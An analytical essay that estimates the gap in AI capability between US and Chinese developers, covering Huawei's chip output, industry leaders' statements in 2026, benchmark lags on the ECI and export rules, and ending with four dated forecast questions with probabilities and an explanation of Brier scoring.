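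Optimists about Huawei point to whole systems instead of single chips. Huawei plans to raise the number of chips in one system from 384 to 8,192, which could suit models that divide their work among many specialised parts. Its software could also improve quickly, because chip shortages push Chinese labs to use its hardware and report problems. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 950DT may already offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. These are good reasons to think peak operations understate what Huawei's customers can do. But even if Huawei's systems became ten times as productive while Nvidia's did not improve, Huawei's 1% in 2028 would count as only 10%.

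Cheap electricity helps China even less. Running all the chips Huawei makes in 2028 would take about 2.1 GW at the 2.1 kW per H100e estimated for Horinger, and China could easily supply that. Power would matter more if China had many more chips to run.

The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI or McGuire, since their share can rise simply because foreign chips stop arriving. At IFP's rate, even a doubling of the American advantage in compute would add only about three months to the gap, so Chinese models wouldn't necessarily fall far behind.

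### What Chinese developers expected in January 2026

Leading Chinese developers were cautious about catching up with the US at a summit in Beijing in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years, but saw the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main obstacle. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned that the gap might be widening.

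Some of the pessimism was about risk-taking rather than chips. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes one participant who said that Chinese researchers get the most out of few processors but are unwilling to take the risks that would let them define the next approach.

By June Tang sounded much more optimistic. Elon Musk predicted that China would match Anthropic's Fable 5 by early 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* treats this as a change of mood after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Tang's January and June statements are compatible, though, because a country can match a fixed model within months while the leader moves further ahead. The January statement deserves more weight because Z.ai was listing its shares at the time, so a warning about its prospects was against its interest, whereas in June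 Tang was promoting a new product.

### Is the gap widening?

Several signs pointed to a wider gap by the end of 2026. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Tencent and Alibaba have little to gain from telling investors that they are short of chips, so their warnings are stronger evidence than most statements about the race. Mint considers the outlook worse for Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, which don't make a profit and need new models to attract investors.

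Test results don't yet show a large change. At release, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on the ECI and Kimi K3.1 Pro was six months behind, a difference well within the margin of error. Both models came out before the November rules. Chinese companies also have stocks of Nvidia chips, and may be able to rent more in Japan or Kazakhstan or bring in H200s that traders are holding in Hong Kong. The full effect of the rules may take a year to appear in released models.

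Some observers still describe the gap as small or shrinking. In September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins called it "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the lead at about six months. That is close to the long-run average, although the headline of The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) describes the lead as narrowing.

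The gap is most likely to widen modestly in 2027, because access to chips and to American models tightened at almost the same time. Anthropic thinks the American lead could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the United States closes the remaining loopholes. The defences would also have to keep working, and Anthropic has an interest in persuading Congress to support them.

### Questions to settle later

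Four questions can test these judgements. The probabilities are starting points as of early December 2026, for others to revise.

1. **Will a company based in mainland China have released a model by 31 March 2027 that scores at least as high as Claude Fable 5 on the ECI?** Read both scores on 30 April 2027. Probability: 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already within about a point.
2. **On 30 June 2027, will the backward-looking gap between the best released American and Chinese models exceed nine months on the ECI?** Use the legislator's definition and read the scores on 31 July. Probability: 30%. The gap has usually been shorter, but Chinese labs have lost some of their access to chips and American models.
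3. **Will Epoch AI's data on chip sales put Huawei's 2027 output at 5% or more of Nvidia's, in H100e?** Read the data on 30 June 2028. Probability: 5%.
4. **If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all publicly adopt limits on the pace of training by 30 June 2027 and keep them for a year, will a Chinese model lead the ECI at the end of that year?** Cancel the question if they don't. Probability: 10%, which assumes that they slow down by about half.

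Once a question has an answer, the Brier score measures how far off the forecast was. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. A forecaster who averages above 0.25 over many questions would have done better to answer 50% every time, which always scores 0.25.
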